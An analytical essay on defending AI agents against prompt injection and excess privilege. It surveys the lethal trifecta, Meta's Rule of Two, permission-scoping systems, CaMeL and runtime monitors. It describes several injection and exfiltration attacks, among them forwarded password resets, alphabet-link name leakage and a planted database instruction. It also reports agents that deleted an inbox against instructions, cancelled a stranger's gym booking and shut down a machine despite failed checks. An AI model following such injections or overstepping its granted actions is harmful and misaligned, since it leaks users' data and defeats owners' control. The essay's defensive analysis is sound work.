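In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it send the private data to an attacker. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

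Through a single connection, a mail assistant can read private data, receive messages from anyone, and send replies. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password reset messages and then delete them. The attacker could use those messages to take over other accounts, so access to a mailbox can expose many services that the user never connected to the agent.

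An agent can communicate externally just by opening web pages. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on Claude's ordinary chat product, which remembers past conversations and can fetch web pages. Anthropic had stopped Claude from making up addresses that contained private data, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out their name. The sequence of pages Claude opened revealed the name, and Paul also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

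Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes something or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes the agent makes. Meta's rule therefore covers an attacker who persuades an agent to delete a mailbox, even though nothing is stolen. If a task needs all three properties, Meta calls for a person's approval or another reliable check.

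Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user can approve a harmful action without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Replying to a message with a calendar

Suppose someone writes to ask for lunch next week, and the user tells an assistant to reply using the calendar. The message is untrusted, the calendar is private, and the reply goes to someone else. Willison's advice would rule the errand out, while Meta's rule would allow it with supervision. Meta suggests three ways to protect a mail assistant, which work unevenly here:

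| What the design restricts | Meta's suggestion | Result for this errand |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read mail only from trusted senders | New contacts get no reply, and an attacker could use a friend's account |
| Private data | Work without real data | The agent can't see when the user is free |
| External communication | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Checking works if the user reads the draft |

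Willison considers external communication generally the easiest of the three to cut off. For this reason, OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. But an assistant asked to send a reply has to communicate externally. Restricting the reply to the original sender doesn't help much, because the sender may be the attacker.

An agent can leak data even by emailing its own user. Willison's collection includes a May 2026 report on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user without approval. A hijacked agent could put external images in such an email. When the user opened it, their computer would request the images from an attacker's server, and those requests could carry links for downloading the user's files.

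A better approach is to reduce how much private data the agent can see. Both frameworks treat an agent that can read the whole mailbox and calendar the same as one that sees a single message and the times when the user is busy. But if an attacker hijacked these agents, the first could leak years of correspondence, while the second could leak mainly the user's availability, some of which the user wanted to share anyway.

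Gmail's permissions for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, come close to this. Some let an add-on view messages and write replies only when the user is interacting with it. These would suit an errand the user starts from an open message, but not an assistant that works overnight. An agent that sees only free/busy information also couldn't tell that a meeting just before lunch was across town, or that the user would happily move one of the appointments.

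Approval works fairly well for this errand because the reply is short. The user can see at a glance whether two lines about lunch also mention a medical appointment. Someone who had to approve fifty such drafts a day would probably read them less carefully.

### Claude Cowork and its connectors

A virtual machine can protect the files on a user's computer by limiting which ones an assistant can access. In Claude Cowork, the user chooses a folder, and code that Claude runs in the virtual machine can access only that folder and a settings folder. The user's own passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic chose a fixed boundary because most Cowork users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

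Folders can be read-only, fully writable or writable without deletion. To file scanned receipts, for example, a user could make the scans read-only and let Claude copy them into a folder where it can't delete anything. The originals would survive even if Claude misfiled every copy. The no-delete setting may protect less than users expect, because permission to write to a file normally includes permission to replace its contents.

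A chosen folder may contain a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to a file elsewhere on the computer. Cowork therefore has to follow the link to its destination before checking whether Claude may open the file. Isolation also prevents the security software on a company's computers from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

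In the attack described earlier, Claude uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Keeping the user's credentials outside didn't stop it, because the attacker supplied the key. Anthropic also couldn't simply block the address, because Cowork has to contact the company's API to work. PromptArmor, which found the flaw, made it public in January 2026.

Anthropic now describes approving an address as a "capability grant". It had to put its fix inside the virtual machine, which could identify its own session's token, because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

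Other services have the same weakness. Google serves its Calendar and Drive APIs from a shared address, so a sandbox that lets an agent read the user's calendar might also let it upload files to an attacker's Drive. A filter would have to check the account and the operation as well as the address.

Connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email, restore much of the access that the virtual machine blocked. A mail connector handles messages stored with the mail provider, so Cowork's folder settings don't apply to them. An agent could also read a file from a read-only folder and email its contents to someone. The damage it can do then depends on the connector's permissions.

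Some connectors run on the user's computer, and Anthropic has moved these outside the virtual machine, partly because some have to communicate with other programs on the computer. Others run on someone else's servers, and the operator can change what they do after the user has approved them. Anthropic suggests first testing connectors from outside its reviewed directory on fake data. It also warns that if a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log will show only a successful, authorised request.

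### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

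Her real inbox was much larger, and by Yue's account it overfilled the model's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier part of the session and lost her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

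No attacker was involved, and the task didn't require permission to delete anything. The gmail.readonly scope would have been enough for the agent to make its suggestions. After reading them, Yue could have granted gmail.modify or deleted the messages herself. With read-only access, the agent couldn't have deleted any mail even if it forgot her instruction.

The requirement for her approval existed only as text in the model's context. Meta's rule calls for approval when an agent has all three properties, but an instruction to ask for approval isn't enough if the agent can act without getting it. OpenClaw later said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval first. That rule may last longer than an instruction in one session, but it still works only if the model reads and follows it.

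### The gym waitlist

Yue could have prevented the deletion by choosing narrower permissions. In the gym case that CoSAI described, the user had less control because the missing check was in the gym's booking system. He was an Australian man named Andrew, and he was fourth on the waitlist for a morning class. His assistant, which Willison (2026) identifies as OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, had already found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

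CoSAI's claim that the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation "unprompted" needs some qualification. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that Andrew had asked the agent to move him up the waitlist, while *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) says only that he asked whether it could help. In both accounts, he wanted a better place on the list but didn't ask the agent to remove anyone.

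The stranger was at the top of the list, and the cancellation moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it replied that it couldn't add the person back. Andrew then had it draft an email to the software's supplier reporting the flaw, reviewed the draft, and told the agent to send it.

CoSAI explains that the agent's authority specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Booking systems ordinarily include a cancellation endpoint because customers need to cancel their own places. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised.

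A tool that could only book classes and join waitlists, if one existed, would have prevented the cancellation, but Andrew would have had to cancel his own classes himself. Letting the agent cancel his places and nobody else's requires comparing the owner of each reservation with the account making the request. The booking system is the natural place for that check because it holds both pieces of information. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a particular person, resource and set of conditions, which would also let a service authorise single transactions.

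The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access (ASD, 2026). Booking a gym class seems low-risk, so restricting agents to such tasks probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. ASD also recommends that a person review an agent's actions, especially when they may affect other people. If Andrew had seen the cancellation request before the agent sent it, he could have stopped it.

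## Ways to narrow a broad grant

The gym's booking system accepted a cancellation without checking whose reservation it was. Engineers can add that kind of check outside the model, and sometimes outside the service as well, to remove much of the access an agent doesn't need without blocking its task.

### Credentials an agent can use but not hold

To upload code with "git push", an agent needs a credential that GitHub accepts. If that credential is in the agent's sandbox, every script, library and tool server running there may be able to read it. Microsoft points out that a list of approved addresses doesn't solve this, because a thief would often use the stolen credential at the same addresses the agent has to reach.

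In Azure SRE Agent, a push works like this:

1. The agent runs "git push" in its virtual machine, and git asks for a credential in the usual way.
2. Git receives a handle, a stand-in that is useless anywhere else.
3. Git sends its request with the handle, and the request passes through a proxy outside the virtual machine.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now running, that the request is going to the authorised repository, that the operation is the approved one, and that the handle is unused.
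5. If everything matches, the proxy adds a short-lived real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. When the request finishes, the handle stops working.

A script that copies the handle therefore can't use it later in the session. A handle for one repository doesn't work on another, and a handle for pushing one branch can't change the repository's settings. Microsoft didn't have to rewrite git or its other command-line tools. Because the proxy also renews credentials, an expired token no longer gives the agent a reason to arrange its own login, as it did in the early test.

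Microsoft hasn't published figures for the delay this adds. Even with the proxy, a permitted command can return a password or key in its output, which puts a secret in the sandbox. The handle works regardless of what the pushed code does, so an approved push could contain a back door. Microsoft also found that a tool server could quietly expand what it offered after the customer had approved it, a gap the company says it has closed.

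Agents shared by a team need a further limit. If the agent has a powerful identity, a junior member could ask it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves, much as the Tymshare user did with Hardy's compiler. Microsoft's design looks up the role of the person asking before the model starts work, and uses that role to determine which tools, memories, resources and credentials are available. The agent never has more authority than the person asking, and may have less.

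### Grants computed for one task

A proxy can enforce a narrow grant, but the grant has to be defined first. Common agent frameworks don't define one by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the frameworks it audited let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorise each call. Three research systems, MiniScope, Progent and PAuth, derive the grant from the user's request.

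MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe, chooses from the scopes that services already offer. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. Formally, it minimises

Σ cost(s) · x(s)

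where x(s) is 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and every planned call must have at least one selected scope that allows it. The user can approve the result once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks each call and attaches the real credentials itself.

The solver is useful because choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can produce a wider grant than choosing scopes for all the calls together. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can each be authorised by more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. Counting methods is a crude way to measure how broad a grant is, but developers can substitute another measure. Xu notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

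Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used at the time, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. These scopes allowed it to modify and delete mail, although it only offered users the ability to read mail.

MiniScope protects users only when an attack needs a new scope. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent has read-only access, so its revised plan triggers a request for full access to the mailbox. The user refuses, which prevents the deletion but also aborts the reply. If the agent already had gmail.modify for labelling messages, an attacker could make it send mail without a new request, because that scope also covers sending.

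*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has finer rules, which cover a call's arguments as well as the tool. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. A language model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

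A separate logic solver, which doesn't use a language model, compares the old and new policies. It finds that the new policy allows more, so the change needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and this change takes effect automatically because it only removes authority. Then the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model follows the instruction and proposes allowing the agent to send email, the solver flags the change and the approver can refuse it.

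The solver can't distinguish legitimate expansions from illegitimate ones. The request to post on Slack and the request to forward the inbox both arrived by email and needed new permissions, so whoever approves the changes has to recognise the difference.

PAuth restricts an agent to exact operations. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth, the usual standard for giving apps access to accounts, works at the wrong level. An OAuth permission can let an agent make bank transfers, but it doesn't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Narrower permissions wouldn't fix this, because the right amount may depend on information that another company supplies during the task.

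In their main example, the user says that if the balance on a Citi credit card is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to Citi and Chase.
2. At each company, a language model translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a "slice", which specifies the calls that company should expect. Chase's slice allows a transfer to the Citi card of a quarter of the Citi balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
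3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the figure and where it came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If a hijacked agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, the call doesn't match the slice, and Chase asks the user about that specific payment. Attackers also can't easily mislead the companies' models, because the models translate the signed task without access to web pages or other outside data.

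The three teams measured different things:

| | MiniScope | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Scopes | Tools and their arguments | Exact operations |
| Ordinary tasks | Success not measured | Success about the same as without it | 71 of 100 allowed as first worded, all 100 after rewording |
| Attacks | Not measured | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | 634 of 634 unauthorised calls blocked |
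| Cost | 1–6% more time; approval for 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests | Approval for 6% of policy changes | $0.002 to $0.038 per task in model fees |

Progent's first benchmark was AgentDojo, which plants injections in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Software approved every expansion of permissions, as a careless user might, which made the test harder. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded. On the second benchmark, ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

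The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that was vulnerable to injection. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without protection, and 0.5% with Progent. Progent therefore helps less in absolute terms when a model already resists injection, though it still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

PAuth got its perfect scores on a benchmark called AuthBench, which is unrelated to the AuthBench that Yan and colleagues used to test whether models can predict permissions. PAuth's benchmark replays correct sequences of calls, then tries calls with a changed amount or recipient, an unrelated tool or a skipped condition. This is a good test of whether PAuth accepts the right calls and rejects the wrong ones, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would find the right calls by itself.

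The other 29 original tasks left out something the servers needed. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels". The details are in a message from Bob to Alice. The servers can't predict her name, her email address or the two channels from the user's request, so they ask the user to approve the calls. The reworded version includes these details.

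The agent can avoid those prompts by reading the message first, filling in the details and asking the user to sign the longer request. But an attacker may have tampered with the message, so the user still has to check the details. The rewording also supplies information the agent was supposed to find. For people who use an assistant because they don't want to look things up, 71% may be a better guide than 100%.

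Under PAuth, each service also needs a language model and sees the full text of the task, so Chase learns that the payment is based on a Citi balance. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could run the checks in its own proxy in front of a service that hasn't adopted PAuth. That proxy would hold the ordinary OAuth tokens, so the protection would depend on keeping it secure.

All these systems must also handle the user's next request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that the user who wanted a comment on GitLab issue 745 then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent should lose its permission to comment, but by now it may have read malicious text that could influence the new policy. Clearing its context would be safe but would discard useful work. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses part of this problem for coding agents by setting an upper limit on the task's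 permissions before the agent reads any text from the repository.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the whole task. It builds on Willison's two-model "Dual LLM" pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) illustrates the pattern with a user who wants an agent to find meeting notes in Google Drive and send a summary to a particular employee.

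In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the request but not the notes, and writes a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, which fetches the notes, passes them to a quarantined model with no tools to be summarized, and emails the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary but couldn't make the agent send a second email, because the program sends only one.

An attacker might still corrupt the data the program uses. For instance, if the program took the recipient's address from the notes, the attacker could put their own address there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies, such as a rule against sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an ordinary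 sandbox that permits email can't make this check.

Labels on data can miss information that leaks through a program's choices. Suppose a program sends an outsider one of two fixed messages, depending on whether the notes mention a merger. Neither message contains text from the notes, but the outsider can tell from the message whether they mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that labels that track data but not this kind of branching are insufficient for some plans. Even a refusal can leak information if the attacker can see the contents of the blocked request.

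Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the original CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. They also found that its protection fails when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the entire request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

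CaMeL's successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to be smaller for better models and was modest for the strongest ones. The experiments left out the policies on labelled data, so they measured how well the design protects the plan but not how well it prevents leaks.

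The separation is hardest to maintain when the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. In the Progent example, the planner can't write a program for the to-do list because it isn't allowed to see the list. Incident response has the same difficulty, since the result of one query determines the next. A program can include branches for expected faults, but an unfamiliar fault may need a query that none of the branches contain.

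*SPA* (2026) describes a similar problem in ACE, a system that hides even the descriptions of installed tools from its planner in case they are malicious. The planner specifies the tools it needs, and the task stops if no installed tool matches.

### Authority on a lease

None of these checks makes an agent give up a permission it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a grant's lifetime.

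In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", under which an agent holds a small amount of authority permanently and leases the rest. Each lease continuously draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent can see the rates when it plans, and can save budget by returning permissions early. An issuer outside the model sets the rates and withdraws permissions when their leases end or the budget runs out.

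The cost of a permission depends on its power and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The forbidden combination is the one in Meta's Agents Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If an agent's session has k of these three properties, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − k/3):

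| Properties in the session | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Request refused |

The formula would divide by zero if a session had all three properties, so no budget is large enough to allow the third. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent may retain what it read.

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can read public issues, which are untrusted input, so it starts with one property. Reading the code comes to 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second property, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3. Reading and writing together then come to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

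In the example, the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six to push the repair, and then returns both permissions. A small surcharge for repeated requests raises the rate for the second six minutes to about 14 units a minute, and the total is 93 units. An agent that leased both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would spend 240 units and have write access for all 20 minutes instead of six.

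In a second scenario, a malicious issue tells an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. Access to private code gives the session a second property, and the surcharge grows with each request. The agent gets access to eight private repositories, but its remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth. The owner then receives one combined request for 22 more, which looks odd because the task was only to summarise issues. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, the issuer refuses because that would add the third property.

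That refusal stops the leak. The budget limits how much private code a hijacked agent can read and for how long, but an agent that can communicate freely could still leak a file in seconds. The refusal also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading public issues. The owner would have to approve an exception for such work.

Elastic least privilege is an untried proposal. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the model and ran a short simulation, which they say isn't evidence of how it would perform. Nobody yet knows whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. Agents might ignore them, or save budget by doing the task badly. The limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they require every credential the agent can reach to go through the issuer. Short-lived credentials are already common, so an organisation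 could adopt the leases and the forbidden combinations without waiting for evidence on the prices.

### Which kinds of breadth engineers can remove

Some tasks require broad grants, but many grants are broad because of how a service or company has set up permissions, and the task would still be possible with less access.

| Source of breadth | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse permission catalogue | Gmail's scope for labelling mail also allows sending it | Finer permissions, or a check on each call and its arguments |
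| Standing credential | A GitHub token stays in the sandbox after the push | A proxy with single-use handles, or a short lease |
| Bundled duties | One account copies a database and can also delete the original | Separate accounts for separate jobs |
| Powerful correct action | The task is to delete the old database | None that leaves the task possible |

Standing credentials and bundled duties often occur together. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically configure an agent with a fixed set of credentials covering every task its role might involve. Noyan proposes applying both a limit for the role and a narrower one for the current task, and prohibiting dangerous combinations.

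Removing this breadth takes money and effort, and some of the work falls to services that may benefit little from it. But it doesn't require a better model, and the agent can still do its job afterwards.

Narrowing the agent's permissions doesn't make the final step of a migration safe, because the agent must still be able to delete the old database. A proxy can restrict the agent to that database, and a system like PAuth can confirm that the user asked for the deletion. CaMeL can prevent a planted instruction from adding a deletion to the plan, and a lease can end the agent's access a minute later. But if the new database is missing a week of orders, the command that the user authorised will delete the only copy of them.

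## When permissions cannot separate needed actions from harmful ones

A permission can allow an agent to delete an old database or forbid it, but it can't allow the deletion only when the new database is complete. Safety at a step like this depends on the model if five premises are true:

1. The task needs a certain kind of operation on certain resources.
2. Some uses of that operation on those resources would do serious harm.
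3. No check that the enforcement layer can compute separates the harmful uses from the needed ones without also blocking needed ones.
4. People can't review every use.
5. Nobody can undo the damage in time.

If all five premises hold, whether harm occurs depends on the agent's dispositions and competence. The first three imply that an enforcement layer that lets the agent do its job will also allow some harmful uses. The fourth and fifth imply that nobody will reliably catch those uses beforehand or repair the damage afterwards. The remaining safeguard is for the agent to recognise harmful uses and refrain from them.

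Each premise depends on how someone has set up the task, and a different set-up can make it false. The owner can also decide not to give the task to an agent. Anthropic made a similar decision about a whole model in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. It expected to release similarly capable models more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

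### Whether the task needs the dangerous operation

In Xu's terms, if a task includes deleting a database, every grant sufficient for the task, even a minimal one, authorises the deletion.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic about narrowing permissions. Companies give people permissions by role because nobody could set new ones for every task an employee does. An agent's task arrives as text, so the paper argues that software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the work. That would have prevented most of the database deletions described earlier, where the agents had access they didn't need. But it doesn't prevent harm from an operation the task requires. The access an agent needs may also change as it works, so permissions computed at the start may be wrong later.

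A better way to challenge the first premise is to change the task, for instance by building a new environment alongside a faulty one, as Kiro might have done. Somebody still has to delete the old environment eventually, but they have only that deletion to think about and can choose when to do it.

A different objection to the second premise is that a harmful use may look like the same operation as a needed one only because the description is too coarse. Cancelling your own gym reservation and cancelling a stranger's are both cancellations, but a rule that checks who owns the reservation can separate them. This objection succeeds whenever the difference appears in the request itself or in a record that the service holds, but it fails when the same request on the same resource is right at one time and disastrous at another.

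### What a monitor can decide from the steps so far

The third premise is the strongest claim, and computer scientists have studied a version of it for decades. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and the step about to happen, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

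Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a partial run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, and it starts in the one that lets the program send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and stops any later attempt to send.

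Ordinary access control is also a safety property, because a violation is complete as soon as someone attempts a forbidden operation. Rules about information flow are not safety properties, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, which can't be determined from a single run.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, but it may also block harmless runs. For example, the ban on sending after reading would stop an assistant from leaking a user's calendar, but it would also stop the assistant from reading the calendar and then replying to a lunch invitation. A monitor could prevent every leak by blocking everything, which is why the third premise includes the condition about needed uses.

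*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to agents. Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant to find a meeting time and allows it to share when they are free, but not why they are busy. The free slots are the same in two runs, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential interview in the second. The assistant offers slot 10 in the first run and slot 11 in the second. Either offer is fine by itself, but the difference between them shows that the hidden reason affected the choice.

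They prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations, no matter how intelligent it is. Each run complies with the rule when taken alone, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm.

In an experiment, nine language models each judged the assistant's actions step by step in 30 trials. Eight blocked nothing in these trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, but also in one trial of a control in which nothing leaked. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider every time, so leniency alone doesn't explain the results. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models flagged the violation in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

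A simple defence in this example is to hide the reasons from the assistant. If it sees only free and busy times, the reasons can't affect its offer. Pandey and colleagues accept this, though it rules out anything useful the assistant might have done with the extra information. Their result therefore supports the third premise only for tasks in which the agent must read the sensitive material to do the work, such as answering a letter about a medical appointment.

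### Monitors that remember earlier steps

Schneider's result doesn't explain most of the destructive failures. A rule against shutting down a machine until five checks have succeeded is a safety property, so a monitor could have enforced it when Microsoft's agent went ahead after three. The third premise should be tested against the best available monitor, but many agents run with much simpler ones.

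Taneja and Weber's *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate, made by their company Pheo, that classifies each command separately. The gate recognised a single command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. But when they split the same act into separate commands to download the script, make it executable and run it, the gate missed it in all three test cases, because no single command was dangerous.

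A monitor that keeps a record of earlier actions can catch such sequences. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent could disclose calendar details in several steps, each of which was permitted, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. With identical permissions and no guard, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, while one running Gemma-4 never did in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 legitimate runs.

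*Tether* (2026) goes further for coding agents. It identifies what an agent's commands are doing from the requests they make to the operating system, and enforces rules that take earlier actions into account. Its developers verified the rules with Lean 4, a proof checker. On two benchmarks, among the runs whose actions it could model, it caught every violation and raised false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases.

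That last condition limits how far such results extend. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the rule's author has found every way to send one. Microsoft recently had to close a gap of this kind. A harmful fact that the monitor does not represent, such as a price stored in the wrong currency, is harder to deal with than an overlooked route.

### Operation, target and evidence

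Microsoft's engineers came to a similar problem from practice. Restarting a service or shutting down a virtual machine can be routine or catastrophic, and they argue that no policy can tell which from the command alone. They say it depends on the operation, its target and the evidence behind it:

| | Lower risk | Higher risk | What software outside the agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restarting a machine | Shutting it down and releasing its hardware | The command |
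| Target | A disposable test machine | A machine that live services depend on | An inventory, if someone keeps it current |
| Evidence | Proof that the machine has stopped responding | A missing or invented check | Whether each check ran and what it returned |

The first two rows describe fairly ordinary engineering problems. A company can label its critical machines and require approval before anyone shuts one down. The labels will sometimes be out of date, but the company can correct them without knowing anything about the model.

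Evidence is harder to verify because software can confirm that a check ran without establishing that its result justifies the action. A machine may not respond because it has crashed or because the monitoring network has failed. If the five checks were written to detect crashes, all five might pass during a network fault, and the rule would then let the agent shut down a healthy machine.

The engineers could add a sixth check after that incident and a seventh after the next, which is worthwhile for faults that recur. But a company wants an incident agent partly for faults that nobody has seen before, and nobody has written the right check for those. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues more generally that many security decisions depend on what an action means, which a rule about its form can't capture.

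Formal proof doesn't remove this difficulty. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes that an agent supply a proof that its actions keep to a contract, which a separate program then checks. The paper distinguishes this proof from evidence that everything the contract allows is safe in the real world. A contract for a database migration might require the old and new databases to have the same number of rows before anyone deletes the old one. If the prices were copied incorrectly, an agent could prove that it met this requirement and still delete the only correct copy.

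### What a fallible check costs

Microsoft is building a guard that would weigh these three factors, let low-risk actions with current evidence proceed, and hold the others for a person to review. The company describes the guard as the least settled part of its design.

If such a guard uses a language model, safety depends less on the agent's model and more on the guard's. This is still an improvement, because both models would have to fail for a harmful action to go through. But they may fail together if they rely on the same misleading evidence. The guard will also block some useful actions.

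In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) describes this trade-off mathematically. For any fixed set of information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using the same information can do better. More information can improve both rates if the judge can use it.

To test this, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction in untrusted material that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the calls would have had to guess. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

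Ray then put small models in front of an agent as gates:

| | No gate | Strict gate | Light gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks but blocked more than three-quarters of calls. The light gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Today's best models would probably do much better than either, so these results are a poor guide to what a company could achieve now, but the trade-off between preventing attacks and letting the agent work would remain. Blocking calls also changed what the agent did next. Among 389 tasks that Ray ran with and without the strict gate, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place.

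*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found the same trade-off in guards that look for outside text influencing an agent's actions. Stricter settings caught more unauthorised actions but also flagged more harmless ones, and settings that flagged none of the harmless test cases missed most of the unauthorised actions. Influence is a poor signal of an unauthorised action because an agent that reads a document for its user should be influenced by it.

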